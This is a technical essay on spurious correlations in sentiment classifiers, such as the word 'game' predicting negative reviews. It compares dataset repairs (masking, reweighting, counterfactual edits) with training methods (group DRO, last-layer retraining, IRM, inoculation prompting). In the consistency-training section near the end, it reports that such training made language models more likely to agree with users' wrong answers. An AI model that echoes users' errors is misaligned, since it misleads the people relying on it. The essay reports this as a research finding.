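| Addition: new sentences to find | 7,490 positive | 6,205 negative |

An even split is the right target here only because the dataset's two labels are balanced.

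### Masking the word

Masking replaces the word with a neutral marker, both in the training texts and in every text the classifier later receives. It takes a line of code and loses no examples. But a marker that replaces only "game" doesn't remove the correlation, because 99.2% of its occurrences would be in negative reviews and the classifier would learn to associate the marker with negative sentiment. Using one marker for several category words works better. A marker that replaces both "game" and "phone" occurs 9,005 times in positive reviews and 10,290 times in negative ones, so only 53% of its occurrences are negative.

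Masking leaves the rest of the topic's vocabulary in the text, and a longer list of words to mask can include opinion words by mistake. When Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words most closely associated with the style of a shoe, the list included "stylish" and "frumpy". Masking is also awkward for a generator, which would learn to write the marker instead of a product name.

### Deleting or reweighting examples

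To balance "game" by deletion, the builder keeps all 58 positive sentences and a random 58 of the negative ones. The discarded sentences are only 1.3% of the training data, but they include almost everything in it about games. With 116 sentences left, a classifier has little chance to learn that "unplayable" is a complaint. Gardner and colleagues raise the same concern about filtering in general, because it can nearly eliminate a very lopsided word from the data. "Phone" would still have 5,484 sentences, so deletion is reasonable there.

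Some automatic filters choose which examples to keep without using a list of words. Gardner and colleagues examined the SNLI examples that one such filter had classed as ambiguous. Far fewer words were correlated with one label in these examples than in a random sample of the same size.

Reweighting keeps every sentence but changes how much each one contributes to the training error. If each positive sentence with "game" counts 130 times, the two labels have equal total weight, and a naive Bayes classifier using the weighted counts would treat the word as neutral. However, everything else in those 58 sentences also counts 130 times, including any wrong labels. If five of them mention a grandson, "grandson" gains the equivalent of 650 positive occurrences and may become a spurious word itself.

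The effective sample size shows how little information the weighted sentences contain. For weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The 7,606 sentences with "game" are equivalent to about 230 equally weighted ones, twice as many as deletion leaves but still very few. The 11,689 sentences with "phone" are equivalent to about 8,400. The builder could instead give each negative "game" sentence a weight of 1/130, which doesn't give extra weight to other words. Together, the "game" sentences would then have only as much influence on training as 116 ordinary ones.

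When the list of spurious words is long, a sentence may contain several of them but can have only one weight. Serrano and colleagues therefore calculated sentence weights that accounted for thousands of words at once. This reduced the correlations in the data, but the trained models still showed strong signs of the same biases.

### Collecting more reviews

A larger sample from the same source would have the same imbalance, so the dataset's builder has to look specifically for positive sentences about games. The video game file in McAuley's collection could probably supply 7,490 of them.

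But if all the new sentences are positive and differ from the old ones in length, date or punctuation, the classifier can learn to treat those differences as signs of praise. It would be safer to discard all 7,606 old sentences about games and draw 3,803 positive and 3,803 negative ones from the new source. This would take about as many new sentences, and among the game reviews, a sentence's source would no longer predict its label.

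Collecting reviews from several sources may also help. Gardner and colleagues argue that more annotators make a dataset less biased as long as they don't share the same habits, and the same should be true of review sources.

### Masking, deletion and addition compared

Zhou and colleagues compared three of these remedies on eight combinations of dataset and concept, such as music in film reviews. They chose combinations with a Bias@C above 1 point after ordinary training. Bias@C measures how far mentioning a concept pushes predictions towards one label.

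They added examples by taking reviews that had the underrepresented sentiment but did not mention the concept, and asking ChatGPT to insert the concept without changing the sentiment. For example, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo's unclear signs. ChatGPT cost about $300 for the whole project, including labeling the concepts and testing prompts.

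The table shows the averages for DistilBERT over the eight combinations. The accuracies are for test reviews with balanced labels.

| Training data | Absolute Bias@C | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Top ten words masked | 4.4 | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| Examples deleted | 3.4 | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Reviews added | 2.7 | 80.4% | 79.0% |

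Adding reviews reduced the bias most and raised accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, though part of that gain may come from having more training data. Deletion lowered accuracy on those reviews for four of the eight combinations, but not on average.

The averages depend heavily on "music", where adding reviews lowered Bias@C from 12.07 to 4.05, almost half of the method's total improvement. For "style", the other concept with a large bias, Bias@C fell only from 11.56 to 9.16.

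Bias got worse in some cases. For the color of a shoe, Bias@C rose from 1.38 to 2.06 with added reviews, 2.54 with deletion and 5.94 with masking. Deletion also raised it slightly for "size", and masking raised it from 3.70 to 4.75 for "acting". Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak effect of masking to the many ways of expressing a concept, which ten masked words cannot cover. This is plausible, but their results for Llama 2 7B don't fit it well. Masking lowered the average absolute Bias@C over ten combinations from 4.2 to 3.0, compared with 2.9 for adding reviews and 3.9 for deletion. For "music", masking halved the bias from 5.35 to 2.68, whereas the other two methods raised it to more than 8. Adding reviews had the lowest average for both models, but masking did better than deletion only for Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues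 did not test reweighting.

### Reviews rewritten by people

An editor can also keep a sentence's topic and reverse its sentiment, instead of inserting a topic and keeping the sentiment. If the editor adds a reversed version of every Amazon sentence that contains "game", the word appears 7,606 times under each label.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* tested this approach with 2,500 film reviews from IMDB, half of them positive. Two crowd workers edited each review to reverse its label while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced or inserted adjectives, while others hinted at sarcasm or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version per review.

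The table compares BERT with a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier based on word frequencies. "Edited" refers to test reviews that workers rewrote in the same way.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

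With the same amount of training data, including edited reviews lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than 2 points and raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT. Some of this gain may come from the models learning the editors' habits, since BERT correctly distinguished edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time.

Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews from six categories, including appliances and software, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Only one of the five models tested did worse on Amazon, where its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.4%.

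Genre words are the closest parallel to "game". A linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave "horror" a strong negative weight and "romantic" a strong positive one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words appeared under both labels in the combined data and stopped predicting the sentiment.

Workers received $0.65 per edited review and spent about five minutes on each. At those rates, rewriting 7,490 negative sentences about games would cost about $4,900 and take about 620 hours, although single sentences should be quicker. Rewriting would not fix a sentence like "I bought this game for my son's birthday" that is labeled negative. The worker could add praise to the new version, but nothing in the original would justify its label.

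### Reviews rewritten automatically

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the workers with a program that swaps opinion words for their antonyms:

1. It takes the words with large weights in a logistic regression classifier.
2. For each word, it looks for a sentence with the opposite label and a nearly identical context. "Fantastic film", for instance, matches "Terrible film".
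3. It treats the word as an opinion word if the similarity of the best match exceeds 0.95.
4. It replaces all such words in a text with antonyms from an online dictionary and reverses the label.

The program selected 32 opinion words for film reviews and 23 for Kindle reviews, and human annotators agreed with about five in six. Wang and Culotta also tried longer lists of opinion words people picked from the whole vocabulary, 282 for films and 264 for Kindle. They tested each classifier on original texts and on versions people rewrote to express the opposite sentiment.

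| Texts added to the training data | Films, original | Films, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonym swaps, automatic word list | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonym swaps, longer human word list | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original texts to the loss of spurious correlations that still hold in those texts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviews rewritten by people raised accuracy more on edited film reviews without lowering it on the original ones. Crude substitutions probably caused some of the drop, especially on Kindle, where the longer list lowered accuracy by almost 14 points.

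The swaps also left some of the correlation in place. In the Kindle reviews, the spurious word "free" appears mostly in complaints, such as one about a free book that sounded boring. Its weight moved only from −1.41 to −0.92. A text without a recognized opinion word gets no partner, so the counts for its spurious words don't change. If 60% of the Amazon sentences with "game" contained a recognized opinion word, the dataset would have 4,587 positive and 7,583 negative sentences with "game" after the swaps, so 62% would still be negative.

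In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes while steering it towards the new sentiment. The resulting texts are more natural and varied than minimally edited ones. Adding them to the training data improved sentiment classification both in and out of distribution, and in some settings they worked better than reviews rewritten by people.

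### When small edits remove a word's lean

Gardner and colleagues worked out when small edits remove the correlation between a single word and the label. Their result applies to the edited texts without the originals. It depends on how often an edit adds or removes the word, and on the edit sensitivity $s$, which is how often the label changes when the edited text contains the word.

If these are independent of each other and of the other words, the edited texts are unbiased only if the original texts were already unbiased, every edit adds the word where it is missing and removes it where it is present, or $s$ is one half. The second condition would mean adding every missing word to every text, so only the third is practical.

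A simple case, in which the editors never add or remove the word, shows why. If a share $p$ of the original texts with the word are positive, the share among the edited ones is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s.$$

This equals one half when $s$ is one half, whatever the value of $p$. For "game", $p$ is 0.8%, so if every edit reverses the sentiment, 99.2% of the edited sentences are positive. The word is then as strongly associated with positive sentiment as it was with negative sentiment before the edits.

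Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label about half the time, which suits a dataset made only of edited texts. If the originals stay in the training data, as in the film-review experiments, it is better to change the label with every edit. Exactly half of the sentences containing "game" are then negative, whereas changing the label in only half of the edits would leave about 75% of them negative.

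Edits from an earlier project fit the analysis. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no words had a detectable lean in the edited questions. In IMDB, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many leaning words as the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that human editors won't satisfy the independence assumptions. For example, an editor who adds "amazing" whenever they need to make a review positive gives that word a new lean.

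### Why the benefit can be narrow

Edits can also teach a classifier to ignore genuine evidence. Suppose a program turns "terrible, it broke after a week" into "great, it broke after a week" and labels the result positive. "Broke" then appears under both labels, so the classifier learns to disregard it, just as it learns to disregard "game".

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proved that training on counterfactually edited examples can make a linear model worse than training without them. In the case they analyze, where the genuine and spurious features are equally strong, this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

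They found a similar problem when they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs from SNLI. When the training edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on test pairs with the same kind of edit, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. On pairs where an editor had replaced individual words, it scored 67.8%, compared with 75.2% after ordinary training. Training on more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI, a dataset with more varied texts.

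The advantage of edited pairs also disappeared with a better model or with more than about 2,000 training examples. On MNLI, the pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited pairs and, for comparison, on 8,300 ordinary ones. RoBERTa did no better on MNLI when trained on the set with edits. One reason may be that an edited text shares most of its words with the original. The set with edits contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

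The edits strengthened one existing shortcut. SNLI pairs with a negation in the second sentence are often contradictions, and Joshi and He found that adding the edited pairs made this pattern more common. Both groups found lower accuracy on test pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

These experiments used sentence pairs. In the film-review experiments, edited reviews did improve accuracy on other kinds of text, but those comparisons used only 3,400 training reviews. It is unclear whether the benefit would last with a dataset of half a million sentences or a stronger model than BERT.

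### The objection to balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing is the right approach. Besides arguing that balanced words can still form unbalanced pairs, they describe an arms race between datasets and models. Dataset builders use a model to filter out the examples it solves easily, larger models then learn subtler correlations in what is left, and the next builders filter more aggressively. On HellaSWAG, a filtered dataset about choosing the right continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. This doesn't prove that the later models relied on leftover correlations, because they may also have understood the texts better.

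Their other objection is that balancing removes useful defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. In product reviews, "I bought a second one for my sister" has no opinion word but is probably praise. Balancing every word, including "second", would prevent a classifier from learning this.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization. They object to removing all of them, and a builder who balances only category words leaves "second" and "excellent" alone. The assumption that games are bad is also unlikely to be useful knowledge, since it probably comes from how someone selected the sentences. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

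One of their alternatives, letting models abstain when the sentiment is unclear, would suit the Amazon sentences particularly well. They gave RoBERTa a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised by how a film had turned out, without saying whether the surprise was pleasant. The model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. To allow abstention, a builder could add a "no opinion" label, which would remove many of the examples in which "game" is the only clue to the sentiment.

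They also propose giving a large language model only a few examples, or none, instead of fine-tuning it on a big dataset. The builder could then put the effort saved on training data into a larger test set.

### Checks after a repair

The builder should first repeat the word count for the whole vocabulary, since every change to the examples also changes the counts of other words. The builder should also check pairs of words, because after balancing by deletion, "game" would be neutral on its own, but "video game" might still occur only in complaints.

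If texts were added to remove the correlation, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them from the originals shows how recognizable they are. The film-review experiments had equal numbers of edited reviews for each label, so recognizing an edit did not help predict the sentiment. Recognizing added sentences about games would help if they were all positive.

The next step is to retrain the sentiment classifier several times and repeat the edit test and the four-cell test. The test reviews should come from a source not used in the repair. The tests should also cover other category words, because a repair aimed at one word can leave or worsen a bias in another. If the repair deleted or added examples, the results should be compared with those from a dataset of the same size made by deleting or adding examples at random. This separates the effect of balancing from the effect of dataset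 size.

Accuracy on the old test set may fall slightly, because the shortcut worked there. In the invented example with four cells, 136 of 10,000 ordinary test sentences were negative and contained "game", and the classifier was right on 99% of them. If its accuracy on these sentences fell to 90%, the same as on the other sentences, overall accuracy would drop by only about 0.1 points. A loss of several points would suggest that the repair had removed genuine evidence or added badly written examples.

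If the classifier also rewards a generator, the developer has to retrain the generator too and count the product words in its new rewrites.

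## Training methods that reduce reliance on the correlation

A developer who can't repair a dataset can still change how a classifier learns from it. The choice of method depends largely on whether the developer has a list of spurious words, a small set of unbiased reviews, data from several sources, or only a pretrained language model.

### When the spurious words are known

If the shortcut is a single word, a program can sort the training texts into the same four cells as the test texts: positive or negative, with or without the word. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use such cells as the groups for group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Its objective is

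$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $\hat P_g$ for the training texts in cell $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one text. Under ordinary training, each cell counts in proportion to its size, whereas group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever cell has the highest average.

In the invented four-cell example, the errors on positive sentences with "game" added only 0.009 percentage points to the overall error rate. Group DRO would concentrate on that cell. In practice, it raises a cell's weight gradually while the cell's loss is high, whereas the weight of 130 in the previous section stays fixed throughout training.

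This objective can fail when a large network memorizes the training data, because the loss is then near zero in every cell and the worst cell no longer stands out. This happened when Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train BERT on MNLI, with groups based on the label and the presence of a negation word. Accuracy on the worst group was 99.0% in training but 66.4% in testing, hardly better than the 65.7% from ordinary training.

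Stopping training early allowed group DRO to outperform ordinary training on worst-group test accuracy, 77.7% to 66.0%. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%. A stronger penalty on large weights, which worked for image classifiers, did not help BERT.

The smallest group in that experiment had 1,521 sentence pairs, far more than the 58 positive sentences containing "game". On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 images, group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training to convergence. But those images made up about 1% of the data. The 58 sentences make up about 0.01%, so a network could memorize them long before it learned much from the other half a million sentences.

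Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each cell's loss, where $n_g$ is the cell's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This gives priority to small cells, which tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. The added term would be about 11 times as large for the positive sentences with "game" as for the negative ones.

A long word list produces too many cells to manage. Crossing every combination of ten words with two labels gives 2,048, most of them probably empty. It is more practical to treat all the words for one topic as a single feature, or to let the groups overlap. The patterns that UNMASK finds automatically can also define groups.

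Another method needs the word list but no cells. He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, describes it as fitting the residual of a biased model. The developer first trains a simple classifier that uses only the spurious features, then trains the main classifier so that the two together predict the label:

$$p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x).$$

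With two labels, multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities means adding their log odds. If the biased classifier already contributes −4.87 for "game", training doesn't push the main classifier to learn the same association. After training, the developer discards the biased classifier. In the naive Bayes example, the main classifier would then score "this game is great" on "great" alone and give it an 83% chance of being positive.

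The method can also slow the learning of words that genuinely express sentiment. In the logistic regression example, 40 negative sentences with "unplayable" gave that word an initial push of −20. If all 40 also contain "game", the biased classifier already predicts their negative labels with near certainty, and the push shrinks to about −0.3.

One test of the residual method used sentence pairs with many shared words, where models often conclude wrongly that the first sentence implies the second. On the pairs where this conclusion is wrong, BERT had an F1 score of 36.4 after ordinary training. The residual method scored about 48 with either of two general-purpose biased models and 57.7 with hand-written features describing the overlap. Knowing exactly what the shortcut was therefore helped considerably on these pairs, but the hand-written features lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from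 84.5% to 81.7%.

### When a small unbiased set is available

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned to recognize the genuine features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the problem is often the weight the last layer gives to each feature. They therefore train the network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set in which the groups are equally large:

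$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The vector $\phi(x_i)$ is the network's fixed representation of text $x_i$, so this is logistic regression. The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which lets the new layer give most features zero weight when there are few examples. Kirichenko and colleagues average the results from ten random balanced subsets. Once the representations are available, fitting the layer takes minutes.

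The balanced examples should be held out from the network's training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this worked much better, probably because a network can classify an exception it has memorized without using the genuine features.

The paper compares this method with group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and the online comments from *WILDS*.

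| Training | Use of group labels | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | Comments, worst group | Comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Last layer retrained | Tuning and last layer | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | Tuning and all training | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

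Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on the comments and 3 points worse on MNLI, and it needed group labels for only a small part of the data. Needing fewer labels matters less for category words, because a program can find them in any text. Positive sentences about games are scarce, though, and retraining one layer takes fewer of them than training a whole network.

Just Train Twice seems a poor match for the Amazon sentences. Many of these express no opinion, so the first classifier would misclassify a large number because their labels are arbitrary. Training the second classifier would then give extra weight to those sentences as well as to the 58 useful ones.

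How well retraining the last layer corrects a shortcut depends on what the rest of the network has learned. In one image experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained classifiers on a perfect spurious correlation. The classifiers misclassified every exception, but the researchers could often still recover the genuine feature from the network's representations, though not reliably when it was much harder to learn than the spurious one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

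### When only a pretrained model is available

Chew and colleagues start from the observation that a pretrained language model has never seen the sentiment labels, so it cannot have learned their correlation with "book" or "movie". They limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from this starting point, in four ways:

- **Freezing the model** trains only the final classification layer.
- **Prompt tuning** also freezes the model but trains 40 extra input vectors along with the final layer.
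- **Constraining the outputs** adds a penalty when a word's representation changes direction. For a text with words $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the penalty is $\lambda\sum_m \text{cos-dist}\big(M_\theta(w_m),M_{\theta_0}(w_m)\big)$, where $M_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $M_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one and cos-dist is one minus the cosine similarity.
- **Constraining the parameters** adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, the squared distance of all parameters from their original values.

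These limits probably work because "movie" and "film" start with similar representations. In the filtered Amazon data, every review containing "movie" is negative, but some containing "film" are favorable. If the two representations have to stay close, a classifier can't treat "movie" as a strong sign of dislike without misclassifying favorable reviews that contain "film".

The table shows accuracy on the biased Amazon test described earlier. Robust accuracy refers to unfiltered reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

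| Training | Filtered test reviews | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Outputs constrained | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Parameters constrained | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Last layer retrained, 5% of unbiased data | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Last layer retrained, all unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

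Prompt tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy without any unbiased training reviews. Constraining the parameters did almost as well and lowered accuracy on the filtered reviews by only 0.4 points. It did better than prompt tuning on the toxic comments (80.9% against 78.2%), so neither method is clearly preferable. Freezing the model was the weakest of the four methods on both datasets.

Chew and colleagues take the comparison with last-layer retraining as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning damages the representations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to last-layer retraining, because Chew and colleagues retrained the layer on a random sample of reviews, many of which presumably contained neither "book" nor "movie". Kirichenko and colleagues would have used equal numbers from each group, so a sample of the same size would have included many more informative reviews. The correlation was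 also perfect, and Kirichenko and colleagues found the genuine features hardest to recover in that case.

Chew and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20,000 for the penalty weight $\lambda$ and settled on 15,000. Higher weights greatly improved robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on filtered reviews only slightly. A developer without any unbiased reviews can't measure robust accuracy, but could raise the weight until ordinary held-out accuracy begins to fall.

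None of these limits removes a bias that the pretrained model already has. If most mentions of a certain brand in its original training text were complaints, keeping the model close to its starting point would preserve the brand's association with negative sentiment.

### When the data come from several sources

A correlation that comes from the choice of products or the selection of reviews may be stronger in one source than in another, whereas "excellent" should mean much the same in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this difference. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the text for which a single classifier $w$ is the best one in every source $e$:

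$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in source $e$. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

In this version, $\Phi$ gives the log odds and $w$ is a number that multiplies them. The penalty measures whether making all predictions in a source slightly more or less confident would lower the loss there. If it would, the classifier is not the best one for that source.

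Suppose 90% of the reviews with "game" are negative in one shop and 70% in another. A classifier that pools equal numbers of these reviews and uses only this word predicts 80%. It should be more confident in the first shop and less in the second, so the derivative is −0.139 in the first and 0.139 in the second. With $\lambda$ at 100, the two penalties total about 3.8. Using the word lowers the summed loss by only 0.39 compared with guessing, so training will remove most of the classifier's reliance on it.

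If the figure were 80% in both shops, both derivatives would be zero, and so would the penalty. IRM would then learn the same shortcut as ordinary training. Randomly splitting one dataset into two "sources" therefore doesn't help. The sources have to differ in how strongly the word correlates with sentiment, and Grunenwald and colleagues found that accuracy after a reversal of the correlation tended to rise with that difference.

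They tested IRM on the Amazon book reviews mentioned earlier, 100,000 texts labeled by helpfulness rather than sentiment. They again kept DistilBERT frozen and trained a single layer, using two sources and three kinds of shortcut. In the first, they inserted "moon" or "sun" so that the word correlated with the label. In the second, the inserted word and the label shared a hidden cause. In the third, they inserted nothing and selected reviews so that helpful ones were mostly favorable and unhelpful ones mostly critical. The final test reversed each correlation.

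| Shortcut | Ordinary, in distribution | IRM, in distribution | Ordinary, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word follows the label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Word follows a common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Selection of reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

IRM scored 3.6 to 5.6 points lower than ordinary training in distribution and 14 to 56 points higher after the reversal. The largest gain is partly due to the wrong labels that Grunenwald and colleagues gave 20% of the training examples to make the genuine evidence less reliable. In a related set of runs without wrong labels, ordinary training scored 41.2% after the reversal and IRM 67.6%, a gap of 26 points. The Amazon sentences with no opinion may have a similar effect to wrong labels, because their labels can't be predicted from their meaning.

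The selection result is the most relevant to "game" because those reviews kept their original wording. But a real dataset may not have one source where 70% of examples follow the shortcut and another where 90% do. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier tests with naturally occurring sources, including those in *WILDS*, found no consistent advantage for IRM. They also compared penalty weights by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not normally have, although the exact weight made little difference in most of their Amazon runs.

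If one source has a higher share of positive reviews than another, the best classifier differs between them even when every word keeps its meaning. In the naive Bayes example, "great" gives a review an 83% chance of being positive when the labels are balanced, but a 95% chance when four-fifths of the reviews are positive. IRM would then penalize "great" too. Drawing equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from each source avoids this. IRM may still suppress "cheap" as if it were spurious, because the sentiment the word signals depends on what each shop sells.

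Handling several spurious words may also require several sources. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the guarantee for IRMv1, which applies to a simplified linear setting, needs more sources than spurious features, so ten independent category words would need at least eleven sources. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can have a tiny penalty and match the ideal one on almost all training data, yet behave like an ordinary classifier on test data that differs enough from the training data. A large network has more freedom to find such a solution than the single layer in the book-review experiment, so the experiment's results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

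The penalty weight can make a large difference on the actor-name dataset, which links Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. The next table gives the overall accuracy across the original reviews and those with helpful and misleading names, and the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Drop, negative reviews (points) | Drop, positive reviews (points) | Average drop, ACAC (points) |
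|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

The lowest ACAC is misleading because, at a weight of 100, Sandler's name made positive reviews easier to classify, which offset part of the harm to negative ones. If both effects count as errors, the average is about 10 points at a weight of 100 and 6 at 75. A weight of 50 or 75 looks like a better compromise, since it removes much of the effect and lowers overall accuracy by about 1 point.

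### Stating the shortcut in the prompt

When fine-tuning an instruction-following language model, developers can describe the shortcut in the training prompt, a method Wichers and colleagues call inoculation prompting. Training maximizes $p_\theta(y\mid c,x)$, the probability of the correct label $y$ given the added instruction $c$ and the review $x$. The finished model predicts from $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, without the instruction.

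The developer instructs the model during training to rate reviews more highly when they mention ambiance, even though this is the behavior the developer wants to prevent. If the instruction already produces this behavior, the biased examples change the model's parameters less. Removing the instruction after training should then remove most of the bias.

In the restaurant-review experiment described earlier, one such instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Wichers and colleagues tried six wordings and found that specific ones worked better than vague ones. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use doesn't alone explain the benefit. Telling a normally trained model to ignore the category when rating new reviews helped only slightly.

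Developers can choose the instruction before training. The more strongly an instruction's wording biased the original model's ratings, the better it worked as an inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. For the Amazon data, a developer could compare several ways of saying that game reviews are usually negative and use the one that most lowers the original model's ratings of those reviews.

The method also worked when the spurious concept was food and the prompts did not list the concepts in each review. That case is closer to product reviews, where nobody marks the category words. However, the method only helps with a shortcut the developer can describe, and the trained model relied more on ambiance when a later prompt told it to. In two other tasks, preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training continues, and half a million sentences would require many more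 training steps than a small set of restaurant reviews.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training needs neither labels nor a description of the shortcut. It rewards a model for giving similar outputs when a prompt or the method of generating an answer changes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big],$$

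where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two variations, $f_\theta$ is the model's output or internal state and $d$ measures the difference. A classifier that labels every version of "this game is great" negative satisfies this objective perfectly, so consistency training could in principle make a shortcut more stable.

Africa and Mani tested this on restaurant reviews with the same kind of link between ambiance and ratings. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the biased reviews, then applied consistency training. Reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, which is what chance would produce. The same methods usually made the models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer.

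Two forms of consistency training, which compare a clean prompt with one containing a biasing cue, had larger average effects, in opposite directions. Matching the model's internal activations across the two prompts raised the error measure by 9.5 points, and matching its answers lowered it by 13.2. Neither result was statistically significant with 20 runs each, so there is not yet good evidence that consistency training removes or entrenches this kind of shortcut.

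The choice of variations probably matters, because paraphrases that all keep "game" don't train a classifier to stop using the word. Training it to classify "this game is great" and "this kettle is great" the same way would address the shortcut directly, but the developer would have to know which word is spurious, as with counterfactual edits.

### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Some researchers propose changing the type of classifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a discriminative classifier can stop learning once a spurious feature explains most labels, whereas a generative one has to model the entire input and therefore also learns the genuine features. Their text classifier is a language model that reads a label marker before the text. It calculates

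$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)$$

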